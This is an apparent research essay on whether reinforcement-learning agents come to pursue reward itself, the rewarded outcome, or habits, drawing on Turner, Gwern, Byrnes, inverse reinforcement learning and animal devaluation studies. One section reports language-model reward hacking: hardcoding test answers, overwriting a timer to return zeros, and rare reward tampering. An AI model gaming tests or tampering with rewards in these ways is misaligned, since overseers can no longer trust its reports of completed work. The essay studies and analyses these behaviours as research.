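The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen objected that Turner's argument applies only to a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents. His main counterexample was AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network that estimates how good a position is with a tree search that looks ahead through possible moves. Gwern pointed out that an unlimited search would reach the end of every game, so the true results would replace the network's estimates. He therefore regards the network as a cache that reduces the amount of search needed, and says that the system as a whole optimizes reward.

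He also cited as evidence that such programs give up pieces or territory when ahead to make a win more certain, and take large risks when behind. We should expect this if the search counts only wins and losses, but not if the program learned to value capturing pieces.

Turner accepts that a search that scores its endpoints directly by reward would optimize reward. But AlphaZero's search usually stops well before the end of the game and relies on the network's estimate of the position. He thinks most of the program's strength comes from that learned estimate, which may track winning or something that correlated with winning in training. The disagreement is partly about how much the search contributes to the program's strength, and an argument about unlimited search can't settle that for a program with a few seconds per move.

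The sacrifices are better evidence, but they show only that the program pursues winning, the rewarded outcome. To find out whether it pursues the reward itself, we would have to change the scoring to reward losses instead of wins. A search that reached the end of the game would follow the new scoring at once, while the network's estimates would keep favoring wins until further training changed them.

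Gwern's other objection, based on an example he credits to the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick, applies even to the policy-gradient methods that Turner had in mind. An agent chooses repeatedly between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no input learns to pull left. If the experimenter then stops training and swaps the levers, it pulls left forever. Suppose the experimenter instead uses the same method to train a recurrent network, which has a memory, gives it its past rewards as input and swaps the levers many times during training. If the levers are swapped again after training, with the parameters fixed, this network will try the old lever a few times, get nothing and switch.

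A simple calculation shows why the agent should wait a few rounds before switching. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80 percent of the time, the bad one does so 20 percent of the time, and the odds that a swap has just happened are 1 to 99. Each failure is four times as likely after a swap as before one. Three failures in a row bring the odds of a swap to 64 to 99, so the agent should still stay. A fourth brings them to 256 to 99, and the agent should switch. This ignores the small chance of another swap in the meantime. A network trained to earn as much reward as possible in this game would come to act as if it were doing this calculation, although the calculation is not part of the policy-gradient update.

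This is a convincing answer to the claim that model-free training can only produce model-free behavior. It doesn't show that all such policies optimize reward, and Gwern doesn't claim it does. He writes that a model-free method may produce something that optimizes reward, and a model-based method may not, depending on the data, computing power and environment. He also notes that the recurrent network could be replaced by a short rule that keeps pulling the same lever while recent rewards are high enough and otherwise changes levers. That rule follows the reward without any model of the levers, so the switch in behavior doesn't prove that the network represents a goal.

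Lee's agents did not receive their past rewards as input, so they could not have detected a change in the target's reward in this way after training ended.

### Byrnes: planners that learn what is rewarding

Byrnes describes an agent that falls between Turner's cases. It has a planner, a learned model that predicts reward, and a separate process that corrects this model whenever the actual reward differs from the prediction. At any moment, the planner chooses whatever the current model rates most highly. Over time, the corrections bring the model closer to the true reward, so the whole system looks like a reward maximizer.

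If we put this agent on the small grid and move the reward to the southern square without informing it, the planner still heads for the target on the next run, because its reward model still predicts 30 points there. When the agent arrives and gets nothing, the model's prediction for the target falls. After enough runs, the agent will plan routes to the southern square, provided it explores the south. An observer would say that the agent pursues the target after watching only the first run, but that it pursues reward after watching for a month.

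This is a serious problem for a simple reading of Turner's title, since the planner uses an explicit prediction of reward to choose its actions. The reply is that a prediction of reward has to be about something, and the model may have learned that reaching the target is good, that red squares are good, or that the reward signal itself is good. On Byrnes's account of the brain, a surprising reward mostly raises the value of whatever the agent began thinking about roughly half a second earlier. That could be the reward signal, in which case the agent would want to get at the signal directly, but Byrnes sees no reason why it must be.

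Christiano also pressed Byrnes on this, arguing that further experience should teach the agent the difference between reward and task completion unless the two match perfectly in practice. Byrnes answered that the first few examples might lead an agent to want the task, the reward or both, and that an agent which already wanted the task might then avoid experiences that would change what it wants. He pointed out that no sensible agent explores everything, since that would include dropping an anvil on its own head.

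Byrnes would therefore soften Turner's conclusion to say that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward. I think this is the version to keep. None of the objections above refutes it, and it is enough to show that we can't infer an agent's goal from its training method.

### Turner's reassessment in 2025

In December 2025, Turner returned to his essay because people kept asking him whether language models had refuted it. These models had become known for "reward hacking", a term for various ways of getting a high score without doing the work. Turner replied that the term mixes up two behaviors. In reward optimization, a system tries to raise the reward number for its own sake, for example by rewriting the scoring program to always return the maximum. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to produce work that scores well, for example by writing a function that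 hardcodes the answers the tests check for. Turner thinks almost all the reward hacking observed so far is specification gaming, and notes that a model tampered with its reward in only 8 of 33,000 trials in an Anthropic experiment.

The boundary is not always obvious. One reader described a model that was told to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer to return zeros. This looks like tampering with the score, but another reader replied that the timer only supplies an input to the scoring rule, as a camera would.

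Turner also withdrew his argument that reward could become an agent's main goal only if reward seeking started early in training, when the agent would not yet know what reward was. That may be true of a robot that learns from nothing, but a language model reads a great deal of text before reinforcement learning begins, including text about reward and about AI systems that seek it. It therefore already has a concept of reward that training can strengthen. This weakens much of his blue-wall reply, at least for language models. He now considers direct reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason and partly because models may imitate the reward-seeking AI they have read about. He also thinks it would be easy to make a language model prioritize reward on purpose, perhaps just by telling it to.

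He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. To prove him wrong, a published result would have to show a system that, given a clear choice, picks a higher reward signal over a completed task more than 70 percent of the time, across a variety of tasks. The behavior would have to come from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations that teach the model to maximize reward. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, such as by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Disproving his second prediction would take stricter evidence, showing that the behavior did not come from reading about misbehaving AI.

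Turner's prediction is usefully falsifiable, but its last requirement makes it narrower than the 2022 definition, which mentions only the agent's choices. A faulty test might fail a correct program and pass a hardcoded answer. A model that reliably chose the hardcoded answer in such cases would be taking reward without completing the task, so it would seem to be a reward optimizer under the 2022 definition. It would not count as one under the 2025 criteria, because it never interfered with the reward signal. Turner's prediction could therefore come true even if such models became common.

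Recent reports about reward hacking describe the kind of case in dispute. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes models that reason about how they are evaluated and deliberately try to score well. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that training produced a set of hacking strategies and a weak drive to use them, but no general disposition.

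### From the training method to the override

Turner's argument implies that training an agent on reward does not necessarily make it want reward, so the training alone does not show that one of Lee's agents skipped a subgoal because it wanted reward. The update changed the agent's action tendencies in proportion to the return, and it could have done this without giving the agent any information about reward or the target.

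An agent trained on reward may still have goals as well as habits. Turner expects training to produce agents that steer toward outcomes such as trash in a can. Such an agent would probably have a represented goal in the sense used here, though the goal would be the rewarded outcome and not the reward. In his reply to Christiano, he considers an agent that practices in mazes. The update strengthens whatever makes the agent go right when the exit is on the right but not when a wall is there, so he expects it to learn something about the maze's layout. He sees no similar pressure for it to learn about the computer register that stores the reward.

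This suggests looking at what the agent had to track during training. If the target moves between runs and the agent can see it, a policy that ignores the target's location will usually fail. If the target always stays in column 9, a policy can earn every point by stepping east. An override is more likely to involve a represented target if the agent trained with a moving one, although a simple reflex of moving toward whatever looks like the target could also explain it. Training with a fixed target gives us no particular reason to expect that the agent represents it.

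## Why one override fits several explanations

Skipping a subgoal sometimes lowers an agent's reward, and an agent that loses reward this way can hardly have skipped the subgoal to get more. Observers often take an override for reward seeking because the shortcut seems to increase reward, so it helps to check first which overrides actually do.

### When skipping a subgoal pays

Let the direct route take d steps and end at a target that pays R. The subgoal pays b, the agent reaches it after m steps, and the visit adds k steps to the trip. Skipping the subgoal returns γᵈ⁻¹R, while visiting it returns γᵐ⁻¹b + γᵈ⁺ᵏ⁻¹R. Skipping therefore gives the higher return when

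γᵈR(1 − γᵏ) > γᵐb

The left side is the value lost to the delay and the right side is the value of the subgoal, both discounted to the start.

With γ = 0.99, R = 30, d = 20 and m = 10, skipping the subgoal gives a higher return when b is below about 2.6 if the detour adds 10 steps, or below about 9.0 if it adds 40. A subgoal worth 5 points justifies a detour of 20 steps but not one of 22. If the subgoal is worth more than about 27.1 points, skipping it never gives a higher return, however long the detour is, because a delay can't reduce the return by more than the whole value of the target.

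Whether skipping a subgoal gains reward depends heavily on γ. For the 10-step detour, the threshold is about 7.2 when γ is 0.95 and 2.6 when it is 0.99, so skipping a 5-point subgoal gains reward at 0.95 and loses it at 0.99. When γ is 1, the threshold is zero, and skipping a subgoal with any positive reward never helps, although a limit on the length of a run could still make the detour reduce total reward. An observer can't see γ in the agent's path, because it is a setting of the learning rule.

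The reward in the formula also has to be the whole training reward. In Lee's experiments, it included a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places, and Lee notes that this probably encouraged agents to arrive late. In the second paper, Lee also tried a penalty for every step beyond the shortest path to the current subgoal. Across 20 test scenarios, this cut the average route from about 411 steps to 338, and the agent still visited its subgoals. The penalty gave the agent no reason to skip a distant subgoal, since going straight there incurred no penalty.

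An override that loses reward is evidence against the explanation that the agent chose the option with the larger total reward, unless its predictions were wrong. We learn much less from an override that gains reward, because a habit or cached values could lead to the same shortcut.

### A stored trade-off can look like a calculation

Suppose a tester varies the bonus b and the detour length k, and the agent visits the subgoal only when b is above the threshold. The agent might be weighing one amount of reward against another, or its policy might just store the boundary between visiting and skipping. Training could produce that stored boundary if the network received b and k as inputs and training covered many combinations of them, because the updates would favor the better choice for each combination.

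The policy wouldn't even need the right formula. With bonuses (b) of 1 to 10 whole points and detours (k) of 10 to 40 extra steps, there are 160 combinations, because a detour on a grid always adds an even number of steps. A policy that skips the subgoal whenever b is less than 0.47 + 0.213k makes the same choice as the exact calculation in 158 of them, so few experiments would detect the difference.

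The straight line is less accurate for longer detours. For a detour of 100 steps, it gives a threshold of 21.8, but the correct threshold is 17.2. An agent that skips a 20-point subgoal at that distance is probably using something like the line. Visiting the subgoal passes a harder test, but an agent could do so by learning the curve without representing the reward that produced it.

Changing R is a better test if R was always 30 in training. Doubling it to 60 doubles every threshold, so the 10-step detour should need a bonus of about 5.2 instead of 2.6. An agent that computes with reward can make this adjustment at once if it has information about the change, but a policy with a stored boundary can't. If training varied R and showed it to the agent, the policy could have stored how the thresholds depend on R.

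### Many reward functions fit the same walk

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward from its behavior. It starts with the agent's policy and looks for a reward function that would make that policy optimal, reversing the ordinary problem of finding a policy that earns the highest return under a given reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the main difficulty as "degeneracy", meaning that the observed policy is optimal under many different reward functions.

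The most extreme candidate is a reward of zero for everything. Every policy then earns the same return, so every policy is optimal, including one that overrides subgoals. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that further experiments can never eliminate this candidate. Any other constant reward works equally well if the agent keeps moving forever, but on the small grid, where runs end at the target, a constant of 1 point per step would favor wandering. With γ at 0.95, the direct walk would return about 6.7 points and endless wandering would return 20.

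Nobody would seriously explain an override this way, but the analyst has to supply the preference that rules it out. Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This is sensible, but it assumes that the agent had strong reasons for what it did, which is part of what we want to find out about an override.

A less trivial ambiguity comes from potential-based shaping, a way of adding rewards that leaves the best policies unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, start with any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation. Each time the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives an extra reward of

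γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is 10 on the small grid's northern square and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 0.95, stepping onto that square adds 9.5 to the reward and stepping off it subtracts 10. On the detour, the agent enters the square on its seventh step and leaves on its eighth. Discounted to the start, the addition is 9.5 × 0.95⁶ and the subtraction is 10 × 0.95⁷. These are equal and cancel, so the detour still returns about 15.40 and the direct walk 20.95.

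An agent with this reward function walks past the northern square, even though it would receive 9.5 points there. The agent still places value on the square despite this override. A one-time bonus of the same size, with no penalty for leaving, would have made the detour worthwhile, since the threshold was 7.55.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environment. For instance, if the northern square gave 9.5 points at every entry and deducted none when the agent left, the agent could step on and off it forever. Counted from the first entry, this would be worth about 97 points, over three times as much as the target.

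The ambiguity remains even if we watch the agent learn. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that certain learners make identical updates whether they receive a shaping reward or start with suitably adjusted value estimates, and that for a broad class of policies they also behave identically. So an observer couldn't tell whether such an agent had ever received those 9.5 points.

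### Goals trade off against competence

All of this assumes that the agent behaves optimally. Without that assumption, many more rewards could explain its behavior. An agent that skips a subgoal that would have earned it more reward may not have been pursuing that reward, or may have pursued it badly.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) makes this precise. It treats an agent as a reward function paired with a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. The paper is about inferring human preferences, but the mathematics applies to any policy.

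For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. On the small grid, this planner steps east along row 4 whatever the reward at the target, much like a habit. We could also explain the same path by saying that the agent gets a point for each step east and greedily collects it, or that it loses a point for each step east and always makes the worst choice available.

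Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest pair of reward and planner doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Starting from a sensible pair, such as "the target is good" and "take the shortest route", a program can work out the resulting policy and then build any of the odd pairs with a few short operations, so the odd pairs are never much more complex than the sensible one. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very little complexity, so we can't even use simplicity to distinguish an agent that seeks the target from one that wants to avoid it and reliably fails.

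They also argue that the sensible description is usually more complex than the odd ones. This argument applies poorly to grids because it relies on human biases, which vary in so many ways that any accurate account of them must be long. An agent that takes the shortest route to a target may have a very short description. Even in grids, though, a preference for simplicity can't strongly favor the goal, even when the goal is real.

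Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add assumptions about what a reasonable agent would want or do. Someone who trained the agent can add some that are fairly well supported. For example, a huge list of moves that happened to contain the right response to every possible target location would behave exactly like a representation of the target. But if the target never moved in training, nothing in training would have produced those entries. The tests below use this kind of reasoning to compare what an agent could do with the information it would have under each explanation.

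### What more environments can settle

Amin and Singh propose a partial solution. The experimenter observes the agent in several chosen environments rather than one, and keeps only the reward functions that fit its behavior in all of them.

Their example is a maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. Another square, y, lies on some of these paths, and the agent passes through it whenever it can do so without lengthening its route. Perhaps only x gives reward, but y might also give a smaller one, and the first maze can't distinguish these possibilities. A second maze with different walls shows that y does give reward. In a third, the agent prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x at least 11. If γ were 0.8, the value in their simulations, this would mean that y's reward is at least 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, of x's. The experimenter is doing the detour calculation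 in reverse, inferring the rewards from the agent's choices.

If the experimenter can rearrange the environment freely, the procedure is fast. Each round of choices between pairs of squares halves the list of candidates for the best square, and the same method finds the worst. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between each remaining square and a gamble on the best or worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. With 100 squares, about 21 experiments would determine every value to within 1 percent of the range. With only one maze, the best result in Amin and Singh's simulations had an error of more than 5 points on a 10-point scale.

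This reply is convincing for the agents it covers, but it makes two assumptions. Amin and Singh attach each reward to a square, which excludes shaping rewards that depend on the move from one square to another. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, note that potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged however the environment responds to actions, so adding walls would not expose it. Changing the discount factor, γ, might expose it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that behavior under two different discount factors can resolve the ambiguity, at least for agents whose training also encourages some randomness. In the example above, the reward for entering the northern square and the penalty for leaving it no longer cancel if γ falls to 0.9. But γ isn't an input to a finished policy, so a tester would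 usually have to train a second agent.

The other assumption is that the agent acts optimally in each new environment, but a trained network with fixed parameters often doesn't. In Lee's second paper, one version of the agent trained a single network on both the final goal and the reversed routes. The target was up and to the left, but this agent kept failing to reach it and drifted right instead, sometimes off the grid. Someone who assumed the agent was optimal would infer that it found reward on the right, where the training reward had never been.

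In the same setup, the start and target were fixed, so "goes to reward", "goes to that square" and "goes up and left" all predict the path the successful agents took.

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) propose a way to compare such descriptions numerically. They treat a moving object on a grid either as a device, which reacts to its input by a fixed rule, or as an agent, which pursues one of four colored targets. Both descriptions allow for errors. The observer starts with even odds and uses Bayes' rule to update them from the object's path. In their experiments, a device's rule determines each move from the previous move and the type of square in front of the device, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules.

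Suppose the agent on the small grid starts out facing east and the other three candidate targets lie well away from its row. Their formulas give the eight-step walk a probability of about 1 in 36 if the object is an agent and 1 in 480 if it is a device, so the observer should be about 93 percent confident that it is an agent. If we replace their devices with four simpler ones that each keep moving in one direction, with occasional errors, the walk has a probability of 1 in 36 under both descriptions, and the observer's confidence falls to 50 percent.

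The agent took the same steps in both calculations, and only the observer's list of possible habits changed. Orseau and colleagues explicitly define agency relative to an observer. They also note that it can be very natural to describe a purely reactive system as having goals. Their example is the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which is much easier to describe as trying to win than as a long list of numerical weights.

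### Five tests for five explanations

The table lists the behavior to expect before any further learning, unless an entry mentions relearning. The entries apply only if the agent has information about each change. If an experimenter moves the target without giving the agent any sign of it, the result provides no evidence about the agent's goals.

| Explanation | Move the target | Make the target worthless after training | Push the agent off its route | Give the same subgoal without a conflict | Offer reward without the outcome |
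|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It represents reward | Goes to the new location | Stops going to the target | Finds another way to the target | Visits the subgoal if this adds reward | Takes the reward |
| It represents the rewarded outcome | Goes to the new location | Depends on whether the change lowers the worth it assigns to the outcome | Finds another way to the target | Visits the subgoal if it uses the signal | Goes for the outcome |
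| It follows cached values | Goes to the old location until it relearns | Keeps going until it relearns | Returns if it has values for the nearby squares | Visits the subgoal if training linked value to the signal | Passes up the reward until it has collected it a few times |
| It runs a habit | Repeats the old route | Repeats the old route | Repeats practiced moves and may miss the target | Visits the subgoal if the signal triggers a practiced move | Repeats the old route |
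| It never learned to use the subgoal signal | Depends on what else guides it | Depends on what else guides it | Depends on what else guides it | Reaches the subgoal no more often than without the signal | Depends on what else guides it |

Running the test without a conflict first makes sense, because an agent that never uses the signal hasn't prioritized anything over it. The tester can keep the same subgoal by moving the start. If the agent starts two rows north of the northern square, the target is nine steps away and the agent can pass through the subgoal without taking extra steps. Of the 126 shortest routes to the target, 35 include the subgoal. An agent that picked one at random would visit the subgoal 28 percent of the time, so the tester has to compare visits with and without the signal. The start should also be somewhere the agent has practiced, because otherwise missing the subgoal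 may reflect inexperience.

Moving the target distinguishes an agent that represents the target's location from one that repeats a route, and some agents trained with a fixed target do head for the old location. But if the target moved during training, a simple reflex could also take the agent to the new location. Cached values can also transfer to the new location if the network stored them by appearance instead of by square.

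The tester can learn more about such a reflex by pushing the agent off its route. If the tester moves it two rows north halfway along the row, an agent that simply steps east out of habit will reach column 9 two squares above the target and keep going. An agent with cached values can get back by moving toward higher-valued squares, but only where earlier runs gave it estimates. An agent that plans toward the target should get back even if a new wall blocks the way. A good reflex might also get around some walls, so the tester should try several layouts.

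Making the target worthless is a revaluation test, which psychologists have long used to detect habits in animals and people. With an artificial agent, the result can depend on what "worthless" means. If the tester changes only the score, an agent that pursues the target for its own sake has no reason to stop. If the tester also changes the information that makes the agent treat the target as worth reaching, the agent should stop. The table has no single answer for this agent because its behavior depends on which change the tester makes.

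Only the last test clearly separates an agent that pursues reward from one that pursues the rewarded outcome. *Reward is not the optimization target* uses this choice to define a reward optimizer. The agent must already have information about how to get the reward without the outcome, since otherwise passing it up shows only that the agent didn't know how to get it. Taking the reward doesn't prove that the agent represents reward either, since the agent may just be following a cue like the lamp.

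Results will probably be mixed, because one network can follow a habit on familiar squares and do something closer to planning elsewhere. A tester should therefore record where each result came from instead of giving the whole agent one label.

### Predicting and correcting the agent

These explanations lead to different expectations about the next override, and to different repairs.

If the agent represents reward, the detour formula predicts its choices, including those in new combinations of distance and reward. If a subgoal adds 10 steps, the agent will skip it for 2 points but visit it for 3. A designer can easily correct this particular behavior by raising the subgoal's reward above the threshold and telling the agent about the change. But the agent will also respond to any other source of reward, including one the designer overlooked.

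If the agent represents the rewarded outcome, it will keep finding ways to the target when the layout changes, for example by going around a barrier across its usual route. Offering it more points for the subgoal does nothing by itself, because it doesn't pursue points. The designer has to change the outcome it pursues or retrain it so that visiting the subgoal becomes part of that outcome.

An agent with cached values behaves predictably given its past rewards, and it adjusts slowly. Suppose a Q-learning agent updates its estimates one step at a time and the target stops giving reward. On the first run without the reward, only the estimate for the last step falls. The next run lowers the estimate for the step before it, and if the agent keeps to the row, the estimate at the start doesn't begin to fall until the eighth run. A new subgoal bonus has a similar problem, since the agent must visit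 the subgoal before the bonus can change its estimates. The designer may have to start some practice runs at the subgoal or lead the agent there.

If the override is a habit, the situation that triggers it best predicts what the agent will do. The agent will reliably override the subgoal on familiar squares, but its behavior on unfamiliar ones may look random. The way to correct the habit is to train the agent with varied starts and targets, and with subgoals that require a different move from the same square, so that the situation alone no longer determines the move.

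If the agent never learned to use the signal, it will miss subgoals that require no sacrifice as well as those that require a large one. To learn, it needs practice in which the signal affects which move is best, though it may not need much. In Lee's key-door task, the last 300 runs of an agent that had failed to clear all the stages were enough to train a separate network to follow subgoals. That network then guided the agent through the final stage.

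A designer who misdiagnoses the override can make the agent's behavior worse. Suppose the agent is acting from habit, but the designer thinks it is weighing rewards and raises the subgoal's reward from 3 points to 9.5 per entry. Nothing changes at first, because the agent never goes there. Later the designer adds more exploration to the training, and the agent finds the northern square and learns to step on and off it instead of going to the target. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this risk more generally. For any policy we choose based on a guessed reward, behavior alone can't rule out a true reward function under which our loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

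## Tests for habit in animals and people

Psychologists faced a similar question about rats long before anyone trained agents on grids. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may expect the food and want it, or the sight of the lever may just trigger a press. Edward Tolman thought that rats learn which outcome an action leads to, while Edward Thorndike thought that food only strengthens the connection between a situation and an action, much as the return does in a policy-gradient update. As Drummond and Niv (2020) explain, the two theories make opposite predictions about what a rat will do when the food loses its appeal or when pressing no longer produces it.

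### Outcome devaluation

In an outcome devaluation experiment, the experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, then takes the lever away and makes the food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after eating. The experimenter then returns the lever and counts presses without delivering any food. If the rat was pressing to get the food, it should now press less. A rat that presses out of habit should press as much as before, because devaluing the food doesn't change the connection between the lever and the press.

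Illness might reduce pressing for other reasons, such as a general wariness of the cage. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, controlled for this by giving hungry rats two foods. The rats earned one by pressing and received the other whatever they did. One group then acquired an aversion to the earned food, and the other to the free food. When neither food was available, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. This happened whether the two foods had come on separate days or in alternation within a session. A later test with the foods confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

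The experimenter withholds food in the final test because even a rat pressing purely out of habit would slow down if each press brought something nauseating. That rat would be learning a new response to the lever, but the experimenter couldn't distinguish it from a rat that already knew what pressing would bring. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to sugar pellets pressed about as much as healthy rats when no pellets came, and pressed less only once pressing produced pellets again. With the rewarded test alone, their pressing might have looked goal-directed.

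Freezing an agent's parameters during a test serves the same purpose as testing a rat without food, and is more thorough. The rat still learns that pressing produces nothing, so its pressing declines and the experimenter needs a comparison group. The frozen agent can reach the target a hundred times without the learning rule weakening its tendency to walk there. But a recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input can adapt even with frozen parameters, as the lever-pulling network did, so the tester has to withhold the reward too.

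Unlike a rat, a frozen agent whose only inputs are coordinates can't register that the target has become worthless, so we can't learn anything from its persistence. The tester would have to devalue the target before freezing the parameters, for example by starting some runs on the target and giving a penalty there. In a neural network, this extra training could also change the agent's walk to the target, because the same parameters affect its behavior on many squares. Borrowing from Adams and Dickinson's control group, the tester could penalize an identical agent just as often on a different familiar square and compare the two.

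### How practice produces habits

In a 1982 study, Adams varied how much rats practiced. After devaluation, rats that had made about 100 rewarded presses pressed less, but rats that had made about 500 still pressed roughly as much as rats whose food had not been devalued. Apparently, the same action could start out goal-directed and become a habit.

Dickinson, reviewing these experiments in 1985, doubted that repetition alone produced the habits. He proposed that an overtrained rat presses so steadily that it no longer experiences any connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets. Reward schedules can weaken that connection much earlier. If a lever gives one pellet for every 15 presses, a rat that speeds up from 30 to 60 presses a minute gets 4 pellets a minute instead of 2. If the lever instead rewards the first press after each half-minute wait, the rat gets about 2 pellets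 a minute at either speed. Dickinson reports that rats can form habits after limited training when pressing and reward are only weakly related.

A trained policy on the small grid is in much the same position as the overtrained rat. Once the agent steps east 97 percent of the time, most runs follow the same route and earn the same return, so further training provides little information about the consequences of other actions. If Dickinson is right, the number of practice runs is a poor guide to whether the agent's walk is a habit, and a tester should check how much the routes and returns varied during those runs. However, a network may not respond to this lack of variety as a rat does.

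### Belief, desire and free food

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria in 1990 for calling an animal's action intentional. The action must depend on a belief that it causes the outcome (the belief criterion) and on a desire for that outcome (the desire criterion). Devaluation tests the desire criterion, but *Actions and Habits* (2018) adds that the effect of devaluation must depend on the relation between action and outcome. A rat with no belief about what pressing does might still press a lever less, because the lever reminds it of a nauseating food and it keeps away.

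Contingency degradation tests the belief by removing the link between action and outcome without making the outcome less attractive. Suppose a rat has a 5 percent chance of receiving a food pellet in each second that it presses a lever, and no chance otherwise. The experimenter then starts giving free pellets, with the same 5 percent chance, in the seconds when the rat doesn't press. Pressing no longer gains the rat anything, so a rat that presses because it believes pressing produces food should stop. Under Thorndike's theory, it should continue, because food still follows a press as often as before and keeps strengthening the connection.

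Unlike devaluation, this test requires the subject to learn something about the action during the change. An agent with frozen parameters and no memory can't learn this, so the tester has to either let it learn or supply the new information as input.

The criteria can be hard to apply. Heyes and Dickinson (1995) acknowledge in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* that when behavior doesn't change, the experimenter may have manipulated the wrong thing. For example, making hungry rats thirsty should change how much they want sugar water compared with dry food, but it changed how they worked for each only if they had previously tried both while thirsty. Without that experience, a rat could fail the test even though it was acting on a desire.

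Heyes and Dickinson also describe a pigeon whose behavior looked purposeful but wasn't. The pigeon had started pecking at a visual signal that reliably came before food. The experimenter then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. The pigeon eventually stopped, so food followed the signal again, which made the pigeon resume pecking. It completed this cycle twice in 40 trials. A pigeon that pecked to get food should have pecked less after finding that food came when it didn't peck, but this one pecked more.

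An agent that heads for a visible target could be doing the same thing, approaching whatever has accompanied reward whether or not approaching helps. Moving the target wouldn't reveal this, because the agent would follow it either way. A tester could instead make the target retreat whenever the agent steps toward it and come closer whenever the agent backs away. If the agent keeps chasing the target after it has had a chance to learn the new rule, it is probably following an approach reflex.

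### Cached and planned control

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed a theory of what determines whether a rat acts from habit or with a goal. In their theory, a planning system in the prefrontal cortex predicts the likely consequences of each action, while a second system in the dorsolateral striatum uses cached values. The brain relies on whichever system's estimates are less uncertain.

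The planner has the advantage early in training. On the small grid, it could work out from a single successful run that the row leads to the target. A system that updates cached values one step at a time needs eight successful runs before any credit reaches the starting square. With enough practice the cached values become accurate, but the planner still makes some errors because it has to chain many predictions together. For example, if each predicted step has a 98 percent chance of being right, a two-step plan is entirely right about 96 percent of the time and an eight-step plan only about 85 percent. Control therefore passes to the cached values after long practice, which would explain why Adams's overtrained rats ignored devaluation. Actions close to the reward should stay under the planner's control for longer, since they require a shorter search.

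Lesion experiments support the idea of two systems. In experiments that Drummond and Niv discuss, rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, pressed about as much for a devalued food as for a valued one. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stayed sensitive to devaluation even after training that would normally have produced a habit.

Support for the prediction about actions close to the reward is more complicated. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Right after the sugar session, half the rats received an injection that made them ill. The others received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. The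 next day, with no sugar available, the rats injected right after the session performed the second action less than the other rats did, but performed the first action just as often.

A second experiment suggests that the first action was not a habit. Some rats tasted the sugar again after their illness and before the test, and they performed the first action less too, although they had received no new training on the chain or the lever. Balleine and colleagues conclude that the first action depends on the value the rat has experienced in the outcome, and that the rat has to taste the sugar again to discover that it is now unpleasant. The first action had persisted because the rat's estimate of the sugar's value was out of date. An artificial agent could persist for the same reason if the devaluation did not update the information its choices depend on.

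### Agents that store where they expect to go

Caching and planning aren't the only possibilities. An agent can also store how often it expects to visit each future state, and multiply this by its current estimate of the reward there. The stored expectations are called a successor representation, which Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define as

M(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ × 1(sₜ₊₁ = s′) ]

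Here 1(sₜ₊₁ = s′) is 1 if the agent is in state s′ after step t + 1 and 0 otherwise, and counting starts from t = 0. M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′ from s, with later visits discounted. The value of s is the sum over all states s′ of M(s, s′) times the estimated reward at s′.

Suppose the agent on the small grid has practiced both an eight-step walk east to the target, worth 30 points, and a three-step walk to a southern square, worth 10. With γ at 0.95, the stored expectation is 0.95⁷ (about 0.698) for reaching the target and 0.95² (about 0.903) for reaching the southern square. Multiplying each by its points gives about 20.95 for the eastern route and 9.03 for the southern one, so the agent goes east.

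The experimenter now swaps the two rewards and lets the agent practice only the last step of each route. The agent learns that the target now gives a reward of 10 and the southern square gives 30. Back at the start, it multiplies its old expectations by the new rewards, gets 6.98 for east and 27.08 for south, and goes south at once. It passes this revaluation test without simulating any step of either route.

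If the experimenter restores the rewards and swaps the last steps instead, the southern route ends at the target and the eastern one at the southern square. The agent again practices only the last steps. South is still better by the same margin, but at the start the agent still expects east to lead to the target, so it goes east.

| Agent | First move after the rewards swap | First move after the last steps swap |
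|---|---|---|
| Uses cached values | East | East |
| Uses a successor representation | South | East |
| Plans with an updated model | South | South |

The stored expectations also depend on the route the agent took while learning them. If the agent had only walked east, its expected number of visits to the southern square would be zero, and no reward there, however large, would affect its choice.

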